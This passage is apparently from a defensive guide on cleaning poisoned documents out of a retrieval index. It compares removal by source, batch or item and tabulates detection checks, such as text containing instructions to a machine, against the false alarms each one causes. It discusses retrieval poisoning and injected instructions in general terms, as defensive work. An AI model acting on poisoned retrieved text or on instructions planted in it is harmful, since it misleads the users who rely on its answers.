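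### Removing a whole source or batch

After confirming that a document is poisoned, an operator has to decide what else to remove. The rest of the upload and everything else from the same account may also be poisoned. To find this material, the operator needs a record of each indexed piece's source, upload batch, version and parent document.

Xu and colleagues compared three scopes of removal in a simulated clean-up. All three removed every poisoned item, but collateral removal of clean documents was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by individual item. The zero for individual items assumes the operator knows exactly which ones are poisoned, which is rarely true at the start of an investigation.

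They recommend suspending only as much as the evidence supports. A stolen publishing key justifies suspending everything signed with it since the theft, and a suspicious upload justifies suspending that batch. One scam PDF on a hacked university site is poor evidence against the university's other pages. Automatic removal by source would also let attackers easily get an honest site removed by placing one bad file or comment on it.

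A hidden document still exists, and copies of it can survive in backups. Restoring a copy could put the poisoned text back into use. The operator therefore needs to keep the removal record as long as any copy exists and apply it whenever the index is rebuilt.

### Matching the response to the check

These responses are judgements based on the error patterns above, since no study has compared them across all the checks.

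| Check | Innocent document it typically flags | Cost of a false alarm | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words and copied questions | Parts catalogue, FAQ page | Loses exact specifications or the best answer | Set thresholds by document type; review new templates once |
| Perplexity | Table, fragment, unusual prose | Excludes writers with an uncommon style | Use as supporting evidence only |
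| Instructions to a machine | Software manual, article quoting an attack | Loses technical or safety advice | Quarantine the affected piece and check whom the order addresses |
| Reach across many sentinel queries | Popular overview page | Worsens answers to many questions | Hold new pages; review established ones while they stay in use |
| Match with a sensitive query | Official contact page, only page on an overdose | Leaves an urgent question unanswered | Review first, with an expert if needed |
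| Near-copies | Mirror page, revised manual | Little for an exact copy; may lose a correction | Keep one copy and review the differences |
| Burst of arrivals | Software release, breaking news | Delays many useful documents at once | Hold the batch and review a sample; allow a short provisional period for live news |
| Close group in meaning | Product variants, reports on one event | Loses several unique facts together | Review the group together; don't remove older pages automatically |
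| Missing signature or approval | Small publisher's page, new regulation | Excludes a legitimate source | Confirm the source, then add it to the list |
| Changed number | New phone number or tax rate | Keeps an outdated value in use | Confirm with the issuer; show the old value as under review |
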